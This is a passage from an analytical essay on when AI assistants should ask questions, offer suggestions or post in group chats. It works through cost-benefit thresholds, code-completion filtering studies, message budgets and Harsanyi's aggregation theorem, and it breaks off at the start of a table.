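Under the best plan, the assistant avoids asking Anna the question a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues' agent always deals with uncertainty about the customer's meaning first, because what it needs to check may depend on what the customer wants. That order makes sense for the "later" flight but is wasteful in Anna's case.

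### Asking first or being corrected

An assistant can also learn by acting, because the user may object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore compare the value of asking with the value of acting and getting a correction. In a simple version, suppose a question costs c every time, a correction costs K, and the assistant's best guess is right with probability q. Acting first is better if

(1 − q) × K < c

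If the loss from asking a question is 0.2 and the loss K from fixing a wrong draft is 0.3, the assistant should draft whenever q is above a third. If it would be sending the invitations instead, and a mistake would mean Anna has to write to five colleagues, K might be 2, and the assistant should ask first unless q is above 0.9.

Their main test uses questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a title that several films and television versions share. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.495 when it answered straight away and 0.619 when it restated the correct answer from a supplied text. At the most generous limits on message length, the agent asked 5.6 questions when its answer ended the conversation. When the simulated user could correct its answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its score was slightly higher (0.562 against 0.553). Allowing corrections took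 the version that pursued information gain from 9.1 questions to a total of 10.2 questions and corrections. At the tightest limits, it also raised the agent's own total slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

In a second test, the agent planned household tasks for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. For people it had no examples of, it satisfied 56% of preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The penalty for asking a question was close to zero, so the agent must have stopped asking mainly because it expected further answers to change little.

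More reasoning was not a substitute for the calculation. With GPT-5.4-mini, ordinary agents asked very few questions at the higher reasoning settings, and their answers didn't consistently improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed every plausible reading, such as four different Santas with their dates, and outscored the agents that asked questions. But the scoring didn't penalise length, so it didn't account for the effort of reading three answers the user didn't need.

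The penalty for asking has a similar weakness. It applies only when a message exceeds a set number of words, for example 100 for the assistant and 50 for the user, so ten short questions incur no penalty. It ignores how often the assistant interrupts and what the user is doing.

As a test of realism, the simulated user replied to a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess", and the agent still did as well as or better than its rivals in most comparisons. Nine people also read conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. But people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, and 6 of those 10 conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

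People could see the intended meaning and still let these errors pass, so real users may correct an assistant less often than the simulation suggests. For example, Anna can only correct a draft for the wrong Thursday if she notices the date.

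## Where the costs and benefits come from

Every threshold so far depends on utilities invented for Anna, such as 1.0 for a wanted draft and 0.2 for an unwanted one. For a working assistant, the designer can choose these numbers, the user can set them, or the assistant can infer them from how people respond to its offers.

### Defaults and sliders

Horvitz doesn't explain how he arrived at LookOut's default utilities. Defaults matter a lot if few people change them. Most programmers probably expect a tool to work without setup and adapt to them, as de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) argue in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, a study of code suggestions in JetBrains's editors.

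LookOut's users could enter utilities for the outcomes, from which LookOut calculated its thresholds, or they could directly enter the two probabilities at which it would start to ask and to act. Few people know whether an unneeded question is worth 0.75 or 0.6 to them. A threshold is easier to set, because a user can raise it until the unwanted offers stop.

Lumiere's users adjusted its threshold with a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more" and appeared alongside any unrequested advice. Horvitz's group also designed a mode in which the system only monitored users and compiled advice, such as a tailored set of readings, for them to look at when they chose.

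A user's slider setting reflects both their tolerance for interruptions and the errors in the system's probabilities. Suppose Anna's assistant is overconfident, and she wants only half of the appointments that it rates at 80%. If it can only draft or stay silent, it should draft when the true probability that she wants the appointment is above 53%. Since 50% is below that, she will move the slider until the assistant stays silent at 80%. If an update later corrects its probabilities, the same setting will make it withhold drafts that she is 75% likely to want.

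Lumiere's slider also appeared only alongside advice. Anna would see it whenever a suggestion bothered her, but not when she missed something because Lumiere stayed silent, so she would be more likely to use it to reduce the help than to increase it.

### Measuring help in seconds

Nobody has to state utilities if an assistant learns from behaviour. Mozannar, Bansal, Horvitz and colleagues (2023) tried this in *When to Show a Suggestion?* They studied the August 2022 version of GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code in grey text when a programmer pauses. The programmer accepts the suggestion with a key such as Tab, or rejects it by continuing to type.

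They measured its usefulness by the time it saves. If Copilot shows a suggestion, the programmer first spends time checking it. With probability p they accept it and perhaps edit it, and otherwise they write the code themselves. The expected time is

verification + p × editing + (1 − p) × writing after rejection

Copilot should show the suggestion only if this time, plus any wait for the suggestion to appear (the latency), is shorter than the time the programmer would need without it. If a rejected suggestion doesn't change how long the code takes to write, this gives a threshold for the probability of acceptance:

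p* = (verification + latency) / (writing after rejection − editing after acceptance)

Suppose a programmer spends 1 second waiting for a suggestion and 3 seconds checking it. If the code takes 30 seconds to write alone and an accepted suggestion takes 10 seconds to edit, editing saves 20 seconds over writing. Copilot should then show the suggestion only if the probability of acceptance is above 4/20 = 0.2. For a short line that takes 6 seconds to write and 1 second to edit, the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8. Copilot should therefore show some long suggestions that the programmer will probably reject, but hide short ones unless acceptance is very likely.

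This is Horvitz's threshold with the utilities measured in seconds. In the first example, a rejected suggestion wastes 4 seconds and an accepted one saves 16, which also gives a threshold of 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. If the programmer isn't waiting for a suggestion, latency doesn't count and the threshold drops to 3/20 = 0.15.

A measure in seconds is easier to defend than a utility of 0.2 because researchers can, in principle, time people. But it leaves out the irritation of a distracting suggestion and any effect on code quality.

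### What the records could predict

Mozannar and colleagues used two weeks of records from 535 Microsoft staff who wrote Python. Copilot showed them about 168,000 suggestions, and they accepted about a fifth.

The formula needs four quantities, but the researchers could estimate only one of them from the records. Their best model of verification time had an R² of 0.13, so it explained 13% of the variation, little better than always guessing the median. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to estimate, so they predicted only the probability of acceptance. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, their model rated the accepted one higher 78% of the time. Without the suggestion itself as an input, it did so 63% of the time.

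Their system decided in two stages. The first model used only the code and the programmer's recent actions. If its confidence was high enough, the system decided without generating a suggestion, for example when the programmer had just rejected 30 in a row. Otherwise, Copilot generated a suggestion and a second model determined whether to show it.

The system could have hidden 25.3% of the recorded suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%. It would have avoided generating 12.9% of all suggestions. If the researchers ignored latency, it could have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

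These figures are less impressive than they sound because programmers rejected 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data. Whether the filter saves time depends on the quantities that the researchers couldn't estimate. The table shows the filter's effect on 1,000 suggestions, 225 of which the programmers would accept. The calculation assumes that checking any suggestion takes 3 seconds and that editing an accepted one takes either 20 or 60 seconds less than writing the code.

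| Suggestions hidden | Accepted ones lost | Net effect if editing takes 20 seconds less | Net effect if editing takes 60 seconds less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 253 | 13 | 8 minutes saved | 1 minute lost |
| 529 | 46 | 11 minutes saved | 20 minutes lost |

Mozannar and colleagues calculate that hiding 52.9% of suggestions would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, and call this a likely overestimate. The correct figure is about 38%, because their calculation removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, but the filter would have hidden 46 of every 225, or about 20%. They acknowledge that only a user study could show whether programmers work faster with the filter.

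The programmer's state of mind may matter more than anything in the records. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, choosing from twelve states such as checking the suggestion or thinking about their own code. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicted acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6% for programmers whose data the model had not seen. But the programmers chose the labels after accepting or rejecting each suggestion, so the labels may partly reflect that decision. A working assistant would have to guess the state in advance.

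### Code completion in 2026

GitHub put a minimal version of this method into Copilot after seeing early results. JetBrains now uses two small models alongside the large one that writes the code. A trigger model decides whether to request a suggestion, using signals such as typing speed, and a filter model decides whether to show the result. De Moor and colleagues write that JetBrains uses these two models because only 31% of generated suggestions reached the screen, and programmers accepted only 31% of those.

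JetBrains tested the filter by giving it to some users and not others. Relative to the rate without the filter, the acceptance rate was 47% higher in Java, 33% in Python and 48% in Kotlin. Users with the filter also actively dismissed fewer suggestions, though this drop was statistically significant only in Java.

The share of code that the tool wrote fell by 10% to 14%. None of these drops was statistically significant, but they occurred in all three languages, and JetBrains's earlier tests on recorded data also suggested a loss. The filter probably hid some suggestions that programmers would have used. Whether this left them worse off depends on how much checking time the filter saved them, which the test didn't measure.

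In a test with about 3,500 Kotlin users, the trigger model blocked about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, presumably because a programmer who gets no suggestion may pause again and cause another request. Replaying old records, as Mozannar and colleagues did, can't show how blocking one request changes what happens next.

Waiting before showing a suggestion also raises the acceptance rate. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), programmers accepted 4.9% of suggestions that appeared without a delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to their behaviour. The three conditions ran one after another, so other changes may explain part of the rise. A delay also gives programmers who already know what to write time to keep typing. If the tool then drops the pending suggestion, the acceptance rate rises even though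 the suggestions it does show are no more useful.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure of benefit

The best argument for using acceptance is that, as de Moor and colleagues point out, it correlates strongly with how productive programmers feel. But they also cite an evaluation in which experienced developers believed AI tools made them 20% more productive when the tools actually made them about 20% less productive. Newer tools may do better, but people's impressions could still be wrong.

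People can also accept code without examining it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) counted accepting an incorrect suggestion as a failed attention check. On average, its participants accepted 18.4 suggestions, only 1.3 of them slowly, and modified accepted code 17.7 times. Some of these changes may have been ordinary further work, but programmers often still have work to do on a suggestion after they accept it.

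Whether developers accept a suggestion also depends on circumstances unrelated to its quality. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites earlier findings that developers accept more suggestions outside working hours and in certain editors. A system that learns from acceptance might therefore offer more help in the evening, even if that help is no more useful then.

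Mozannar and colleagues found another problem with using predicted acceptance to choose what to suggest. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions and had their model rate every opening portion of the correct code, from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the whole solution. The whole solution was the best suggestion, since all of it was correct. But when the programmer had already written at least one line, the model gave its highest rating to a portion within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, that portion was only the first token.

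Short suggestions have an advantage because they contain fewer chances for error. If each line is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a seven-line suggestion is entirely right only 48% of the time, though it saves far more work when it is right. Mozannar and colleagues note that their model learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, so the bias toward short suggestions may be weaker in other systems.

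The acceptance rate also doesn't account for what would have happened without help. Suppose Anna accepts 90 of every 100 drafts for her weekly team meeting, but would have entered 88 of them herself. She accepts only 40 of every 100 drafts for dates buried in long e-mail threads, but would have entered only 15 of those herself. Per 100 drafts, the team meeting drafts add 2 appointments to her calendar and the e-mail drafts add 25. An assistant that maximised acceptance would concentrate on the team meeting, where it saves her little more than typing.

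Rejected suggestions can help too, for example by reminding a programmer of a function's name, but a system that learns from acceptance counts them as failures. When the assistant stays silent, it gets no feedback. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback and warn that it favours moments when people accept easily, while people who could have benefited may get no offers.

JetBrains has this problem with its own filter. While the old filter is running, users can't judge the suggestions it hides, so the researchers must switch it off to collect unbiased data for a new one. Doing so makes the product noticeably worse for the affected users, so the researchers had much less training data for the filter.

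The provider's interests can make matters worse. A company can easily count acceptances and time spent in its product, and both make good advertising, but its records don't show the time a user saved by not needing the product. Tang and colleagues advise against automatically treating trust, engagement or acceptance as something to maximise. The provider's interests can also favour fewer suggestions, because each one uses computing power that the provider pays for. JetBrains built its trigger and filter models partly to save money.

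### Withholding help at random

An assistant can find out what its help adds by sometimes withholding it at random. Tang and colleagues suggest micro-randomised trials, in which the system decides by chance at each suitable moment whether to offer help or stay silent, and records the probability it used. The researchers measure an outcome users care about, such as whether the appointment is in the calendar a day later. This would show that Anna enters 88 team meetings out of 100 on her own but only 15 of the buried dates.

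The recorded probabilities also let researchers estimate how well another policy would have done. Suppose the assistant offered help at a random 20% of moments. To estimate the value of always offering it, researchers count the result of each such moment five times, since it stands for itself and four moments of silence. In general,

value of the new policy = average of (new probability / old probability) × result

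where both probabilities are those of the action that the assistant actually took. The method works only if the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. A filter that always hides suggestions with less than a 10% chance of acceptance provides no evidence about them.

The method also gets harder when one offer affects the next, because researchers then have to compare whole sequences of decisions. If a session contains ten decisions and the assistant chooses silence at random half the time, only about one session in 1,024 will show what happens when it never speaks. JetBrains avoids this problem by assigning each user to one version of its tool. This captures how offers affect one another but doesn't show which suggestions helped.

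Randomly withholding help in a trial may also hurt people. Tang and colleagues limit such trials to cases where there is real doubt about which choice is better, and they require ethics approval and safeguards. Anna's assistant could reasonably randomize whether it drafts an appointment, but not whether it tells her that a meeting starting in ten minutes has moved to another building.

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 66 people into three groups to solve Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to let a red car out. One group had no help. The second could press a button to have a program make as many moves as they chose. The third chose before each puzzle how long they had to be idle before the program stepped in, and how many moves it would make. The program always followed the shortest solution, so the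 two kinds of help differed only in what triggered them.

The players knew the costs. They started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the program made. Their bonus was the average amount left over. Since the program needed up to a second per move, buying a move paid off only if the player would have needed more than about six seconds to find and make an equally good one.

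All three groups made similar progress. The players with help wasted fewer moves, but the group without help had the most money left. Its lead was barely significant over the timer group (p = 0.049) and not significant over the button group (p = 0.080). So even with the prices on the screen, people seem to have bought more help than it was worth, unless they valued being spared the effort. Users who have to assign their own values to interruptions and missed help are unlikely to do better.

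The timer group rated the program's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 and the button group at 4.1, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.097). It became significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people received help or how far they got. The trigger may have influenced both, so I give more weight to the unadjusted comparison. With only 22 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences.

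In the group without help, 10 of the 12 people who planned their moves said they would have preferred to ask for help, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error would have preferred the program to offer it after failed attempts. The groups are small, but the answers suggest that a single default would suit some people badly.

Other studies are more favourable to unprompted help. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Valerie Chen and others in which an assistant improved programmers' productivity and experience by making unrequested suggestions based on their code and chat history. They also cite a 2024 study in which people looking for usability problems performed about equally well regardless of when suggestions came, but preferred them just after a problem had occurred.

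Long-term evidence is missing. Tang and colleagues compared 13 tests and studies of proactive systems. Eleven measured no outcomes for people, and the other two measured only short-term ones. One of the two, SCALA, ran in classrooms for a semester with 1,508 students. To protect privacy, it didn't link students to their questions, so it can't show whether any individual student learned more over the semester.

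## How the threshold moves when a message reaches several people

So far, only the person who might benefit from a message has read it. In a group chat, an offer meant for Anna also takes the attention of Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ella, which Horvitz's threshold doesn't account for.

### One person may want the help and everyone reads it

Suppose the assistant can answer Ben's message about Thursday at ten by posting a draft appointment for Anna in the chat. As in the one-person example, she gains g = 0.7 if she wants it and loses L = 0.8 if she doesn't. Each of the others loses the reader cost c, which is the attention they spend on a message they did not need. They lose it whether or not Anna wants the draft. In a group of n people, the expected value of posting is

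p × g − (1 − p) × L − (n − 1) × c

The assistant should post if this is above zero, so the threshold is

p* = (L + (n − 1)c) / (L + g)

I derived this formula and its variants below from Horvitz's rule, so they are not findings from the literature. The thresholds for three reader costs are:

| People in the chat | c = 0.03 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
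| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.80 | Never post |
| 8 | 0.67 | Never post | Never post |

With c at 0.1, no probability is high enough to produce a net gain in a group of eight. Even if the assistant were certain that Anna wanted the draft, her gain of 0.7 would only equal the combined loss of the other seven readers.

The threshold reaches 1 when the group has 1 + g/c people. This size doesn't depend on L, because an assistant that is certain a draft is wanted runs no risk of posting an unwanted one. An unwanted draft in a chat may bother Anna much less than one that covers her screen. If L were 0.1, the threshold for five people would fall from 0.80 to 0.63, but the limit would still be eight people.

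Readers also lose different amounts from the same message. If Ella is concentrating on other work and loses 0.3, while Ben, Chloe and Dev lose 0.03 each, the total is 0.39 and the threshold is 0.79. One person who is concentrating can add more to the total than several who are idly following the chat.

### How much attention a message takes

Reading time gives a lower limit for c, since it leaves out the effort of returning to one's own work. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 89 people chatted in groups of two to four about research or a planned trip, then wrote factual messages that an AI system could usefully have added. The median message had 67 words, while the median turn in the chats had 10.

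At 240 words a minute, 67 words take about 17 seconds to read, or 67 seconds for four readers. If the draft saves Anna a minute, the message takes more time from the others than it saves her, even if she is sure to want it. A ten-word offer takes them 10 seconds in total. If Anna's minute is worth g = 0.7, each reader loses about 0.2 by reading the long message and 0.03 by reading the short one. In a group of five, the assistant should never post the long one, but it can post the short one if it is more than 61% sure Anna wants it. Cutting the message to ten words helps more here than any improvement in guessing what Anna wants.

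A message takes more of a large group's time when it is spoken than when it is written. Palme, in *The optimal Group Size in Computer Mediated Communication*, compares the time a group of twelve spends on the same content in writing and in a meeting. Typing takes the sender 3.6 minutes and reading takes each of the others 0.47 minutes, or 8.8 minutes in all. Saying it aloud takes 1.2 minutes of all twelve people's time, or 14.4 minutes. On these estimates, writing takes less total time in groups of about five or more. A listener spends about 2.6 times as long as a reader, so a reader cost of 0.1 in a chat becomes about 0.26 in a meeting. At that cost, an assistant should not speak up for one person's benefit in a group of four or more.

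Palme's sender also spends several minutes typing each message, which discourages idle ones. An assistant writes with almost no effort, so nearly all the time spent on its messages is the readers'. GroupLens' *Learning to Ignore* (2021) gives the example of a university where staff could e-mail more than 20,000 employees at the press of a button. If each employee spent two minutes on an e-mail (an assumed figure), at 50 cents a minute, it would use up $20,000 of working time, none of it charged to the sender.

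In Microsoft's usage data up to February 2025, the average worker already received 153 Teams messages each weekday and 117 emails a day, and emails to 20 or more people had risen by 7% in a year. Microsoft offers AI as the remedy. Its figure of an interruption every two minutes covers only the fifth of users who receive the most messages. The counts also don't measure how much another message would disrupt the people who receive it.

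### An earlier rule that counts both sides

*Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) is the closest precedent for adding up gains and losses. Kamar, Gal and Grosz designed a board game in which a person and a computer agent each chased a moving goal. The person could see both goals, but the agent could see its own only at the start. Once per game, the agent could ask the person where the agent's goal was. If the person agreed to answer, both players missed a turn.

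The agent calculated how much an interruption would change its own expected score and the person's, and interrupted to ask when the sum of the two changes was positive. Adding them was clearly the right rule because the players shared a combined score. In a group chat, Ella gets no share of the minute that Anna saves, so it is less clear that the assistant may trade one member's gain against another's loss when they want different things.

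Kamar and colleagues ran 768 games with 26 people. When an interruption would raise the joint score substantially, people accepted 79% to 100% of requests, depending on the stage of the game. When it would raise the score only slightly, they accepted less often, especially if they thought a computer was asking. Early in the game, they accepted 27% of these requests when they thought their partner was a computer and 72% when they thought it was a person, although the partner was always a computer.

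People's decisions also followed the effect on their own play more closely than the effect on their partner's, even though only the combined effect counted. Members of a chat have much less reason to care about the combined effect. A message that passes the group test may still lead Ella to mute the chat, and she then misses messages she needs. She also can't decline the interruption, as the players could, because she has already read the message.

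### When the whole group wants the same thing

Suppose instead that all five people either want the appointment or don't, and have the same utilities as Anna. The expected value of posting is then

n × (p × g − (1 − p) × L)

Group size multiplies the gains and losses equally, so it doesn't affect the threshold, which returns to L/(L + g), or 0.53.

Most messages concern some members and not others. If k of the n people share the goal and the utilities, and the others only read, the threshold is

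p* = (L + c × (n − k)/k) / (L + g)

In a group of five with c at 0.1, the threshold is 0.80 if one person may want the help, 0.63 if two may and 0.58 if three may. The ratio of bystanders to people who may benefit determines the threshold, so a relevant message to a large team can be easier to justify than a personal one to a small group.

Wang and colleagues' study suggests that bystanders can be rare in a small group with a common task. For each message, the group's members marked the best place for it in the conversation or said that it should not appear at all. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments were rejections. The people who wrote the messages made 384 of the judgments, but even if all 44 rejections came from the other members, they would be only about 6% of those members' judgments.

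The result probably makes real assistants look better than they are. The participants shared an interest in the topic, wrote the messages to be helpful, and judged them after the conversation had ended, when reading them no longer interrupted anything. The first formula better describes a chat in which Ella has no part in the budget.

### When somebody else would say it anyway

Chloe may answer Ben's question before the assistant does. The assistant's message helps Anna only if nobody else would have provided the same help, just as an alert is worth only the delay it saves compared with her finding the message herself. If the chance that another member will say it is q, the gain shrinks to (1 − q)g:

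p* = (L + (n − 1)c) / (L + (1 − q)g)

When q is 0.5, Anna can gain at most 0.35 from the message, which raises the threshold for speaking from 0.53 to 0.70 even if we ignore what the other readers lose. In a group of five where each of the other four readers loses c = 0.1, they lose 0.4 in total. This is more than Anna could gain, so the assistant should never speak. With the same group size and the same c, this is true whenever q is above 0.43.

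This may be too strict, because the assistant's message could make Chloe's unnecessary. Suppose Chloe would reply only if Anna wanted help, and her reply would be as long as the assistant's. The group then reads one message either way when Anna wants help. Speaking gains the group 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.15 in that case and loses it 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 when she doesn't want help. The threshold is 1.2/1.35, or 0.89, which is very high but can be met. It would fall further if we also counted the time Chloe saves by not typing.

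The assistant can also wait to see whether anyone answers. Suppose another member answers half the time, and 80% of those answers come within two turns. After two turns without an answer, q drops from 0.5 to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The stricter formula then gives a threshold of 0.87 for five people, whereas at q = 0.5 it ruled out speaking. As with alerts, waiting is worthwhile only if the help keeps its value in the meantime.

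Some assistants are designed to give a group time to solve its own problems before they speak. *ProACT* (2026), on agents in multi-user collaboration, treats silence as the right choice when the group is already making progress or repairing a problem itself. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech agent that joins a meeting with a copy of the document under discussion. When people misstate a fact or can't find one, Jarvis offers it only if the problem comes up in a second turn and nobody has fixed it.

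In simulated conversations where a speaker corrected their own mistake, Jarvis stayed silent after the correction in 97% of cases. Without the wait and the check, it stayed silent in only 16%, and in 80% it spoke before the speaker made the correction. The script always placed the correction two turns after the mistake, which favors an agent that waits about that long, but real people may take longer.

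Oh and colleagues also ran 14 live sessions, with two or three participants each, which give a rough idea of q. Jarvis could have addressed 223 mistakes and open questions in these sessions. The participants dealt with 19 first, Jarvis acted on 155, and 49 remained unresolved. The participants would presumably have handled some of the 155 themselves, so q could be anything from 9% to 78%. With five readers, the threshold is about 0.83 at the lower figure, and at the higher one the assistant should not speak at all. A session leader planted 84 of the mistakes, many of them in details that participants were unlikely to remember, so q may be higher in ordinary meetings.

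Randomly withholding some of the agent's corrections would narrow the range. But q might still change over time, because members who come to expect the agent to catch mistakes may stop looking for them.

### Telling one person privately

The assistant can avoid the reader cost by sending the draft to Anna alone, which brings the threshold back to 0.53, or to 0.70 if there is a 50% chance that somebody else would help her. But a private message doesn't create shared knowledge. Suppose Dev is right that the group settled the budget last week. If the assistant tells only Anna, Ben and Chloe will go on planning the meeting. If it tells each of them privately, they will all know, but Ben won't know that Chloe knows, so he may still keep Thursday free in case she turns up. A message in the group chat lets everyone see that the others have been told, and lets them object if the assistant is wrong.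 Oh and colleagues similarly contrast Jarvis with assistants that show suggestions on smart glasses or whisper to one wearer, so that the rest of the group never sees the advice. If shared knowledge is worth s to the group, the assistant should post publicly when s exceeds (n − 1)c, which is 0.4 for five people.

### Why messages that pass the test can still be too many

Suppose the assistant has twelve messages for the group in one day. Each has an expected value of +0.05 after subtracting 0.4 for the burden on the four readers, so each passes the test on its own. But messages become more tiresome as they add up. If the burden on each reader rises by 0.01 with every message already sent that day, the first message is worth 0.05, the second 0.01 and the third −0.03. Sending all twelve gives a total of −2.04, while stopping after two gives +0.06.

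The error comes from evaluating each message as if it were the only one. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2013), in *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*, make the same criticism of methods that assume an agent can communicate only at the present moment. These methods depart from the best policy when the agent can communicate often. In their own board game, the agent could interrupt only once, so the burden of interruptions couldn't build up.

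Replies can add to the burden a message puts on readers. *Group Size in Forum (Web 2.0) Systems* assumes that each message in a group of N people prompts 0.05 × (N − 1) further messages on average. For five people this is 0.2, so one message leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 messages, counting replies to replies. For eleven people the total is two. Above 21 people, each message prompts more than one other, and the discussion sustains itself. The 0.05 is only illustrative, and members may want some of the replies, but an assistant that counts only its own message will underestimate the burden.

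People have complained about how much e-mail they receive for almost as long as e-mail has existed. Palme (1984), in *You Have 134 Unread Mail! Do You Want To Read Them Now?*, blamed overload on how easily people could write to large groups, and on systems that gave the sender too much control and the receiver too little.

A message budget restores some of that control by limiting how many unprompted messages the assistant may send in a day or a conversation. Like Tang and colleagues' limit on interruptions, it has the same effect as an extra penalty on every message. If that penalty is 0.15, the threshold for five people rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The designer can raise the penalty until the expected number of messages fits the budget.

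Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested budgets on questions to a single user. They ran eight language models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. The budget allowed between one and three questions per task, not counting those that the company's rules required. Each question added one unit to the attention cost, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. The results, on scales from 0 to 100, were:

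| Method | Task reward | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Separate test for each question | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Budget | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| Budget, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 |

Testing each question separately, with a method adapted from Dong and colleagues, didn't reduce the demand on attention, while the budget more than halved it. The test compared an estimate of the information gained with a threshold that somebody had to choose, so a stricter test might have done better. The budget also lowered the reward by 4.7 points. On these scales, the budget is worthwhile for anyone willing to give up at least 0.3 points of reward to save a point of attention.

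A budget helps less when the assistant needs many answers. In a second test, simulated users each held between 2 and 20 clues to a research question and revealed one each time the assistant asked. Budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention only from 19.0 to 16.0, while the reward fell from 32.7 to 29.6. The budget would be worthwhile here only if the user valued a point of attention about as highly as a point of reward.

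A budget also does not determine which messages are worth sending, so Zhang and colleagues had the model check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers and the facts it had already found. The model could then drop, replace or ask the question. This cut the attention cost by another 13%, with little loss of reward.

None of these simulated users shared a conversation with anyone else, so a group budget needs three changes. It should count every reader. With 20 readings a day, an assistant could post four messages to a chat of five or send 20 private ones, so it has a reason to write to Anna alone when only she needs the help. The budget should also count length, because a cap on the number of messages alone would encourage the assistant to pack several into one long post. Finally, it should limit the unneeded messages each person receives. Otherwise, messages about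 the budget meeting could use up most of Ella's attention while the group stayed within its allowance.

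## Whose goals and beliefs count when members differ

The thresholds for a group added Anna's gain to the other readers' losses, which assumes that one unit of utility means the same for all of them. Horvitz's rule for one user doesn't need that assumption, because doubling all of Anna's utilities leaves her threshold unchanged. In a group, doubling Anna's utilities but not Chloe's doubles Anna's weight in the assistant's decision.

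Designers have mostly avoided the problem by assuming a single user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review, points out that the standard chat format has one "user" role for all human input and that training commonly reduces people's feedback to a single objective.

Somebody also has to decide who the assistant's principals are, meaning the people whose goals it should serve. If Anna brings her own assistant into the chat, she is its only principal. According to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), such an agent should protect her private information, hold to her stated positions when Ben presses it, and decline requests she hasn't authorised, without becoming so defensive that it refuses her own requests. It can still maximise her expected utility, though it should take into account the effort others spend reading its messages. An assistant that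 all five share has five principals, so maximising one person's utility no longer makes sense.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic answer in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem has four conditions, which look like this for a shared assistant:

- Each member ranks risky options by expected utility.
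- The assistant, choosing for the group, also ranks them by expected utility.
- If every member finds one option at least as good as another, so does the assistant. If, in addition, some member finds it better, the assistant ranks it higher. Economists call this the Pareto principle.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

An assistant that meets these conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

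Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the adding comes from. Suppose Anna wants an agenda, Chloe wants a summary of last week's discussion, and neither cares about the other's request. The assistant could toss a coin and provide both on heads and neither on tails. Or it could provide only Anna's on heads and only Chloe's on tails. Each of them has a 50% chance of getting what she wants either way, so both are indifferent, and the assistant must be too. If W is the assistant's utility and W(neither) is 0, then

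½ × W(both) = ½ × W(Anna only) + ½ × W(Chloe only)

so W(both) is the sum of the other two.

W(Anna only) is Anna's weight, and W(Chloe only) is Chloe's. The assistant could set them to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0.1 and 0.9, and satisfy all four conditions in both cases. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the weights, which can change the decision. If a proposal for Thursday at ten has a value of 0.7 to Anna and −0.5 to Chloe, the assistant should post it when their weights are equal, but not when Chloe's weight is more than 1.4 times Anna's.

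One way to set the weights is to rescale each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Applying Horvitz's scale to each member separately would do this, and the person applying it might not notice that they had made a choice about fairness. The rescaling gives someone who hardly cares which day the group picks as much influence as someone who will miss a medical appointment if the group picks the wrong one.

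Another of Harsanyi's arguments leads to equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being any member and having that member's preferences. Such an observer would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, object that the observer may not have access to everything that shapes another person's preferences. An assistant has the same problem if it has worked with Anna for a year and Ella for a week.

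Another objection concerns equality. Anna and Chloe might both think the first coin toss is fairer, because it never leaves one of them out. And if only one of them can have a meeting slot, an assistant that weights them equally will rate tossing a coin for it the same as always giving it to Anna, provided the slot is worth the same to both. The coin gives both women an equal chance, though one of them still ends up without the slot. Mongin and Pivato credit Peter Diamond with extending such egalitarian objections to risky choices in 1967.

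### A proposal that both favour for opposite reasons

People in a group chat often disagree about the facts as well, which breaks Harsanyi's fourth condition. Suppose Anna and Ben are considering the budget meeting. Anna wants to present the budget to the finance director and would find the meeting a waste if the director didn't come. Ben wants to go through some awkward mistakes before the director sees them. Anna is 90% sure the director will come, and Ben thinks the chance is only 10%. Without a meeting, both have a utility of 0.

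| | Probability that the director comes | Utility if she comes | Utility if she doesn't | Expected utility of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
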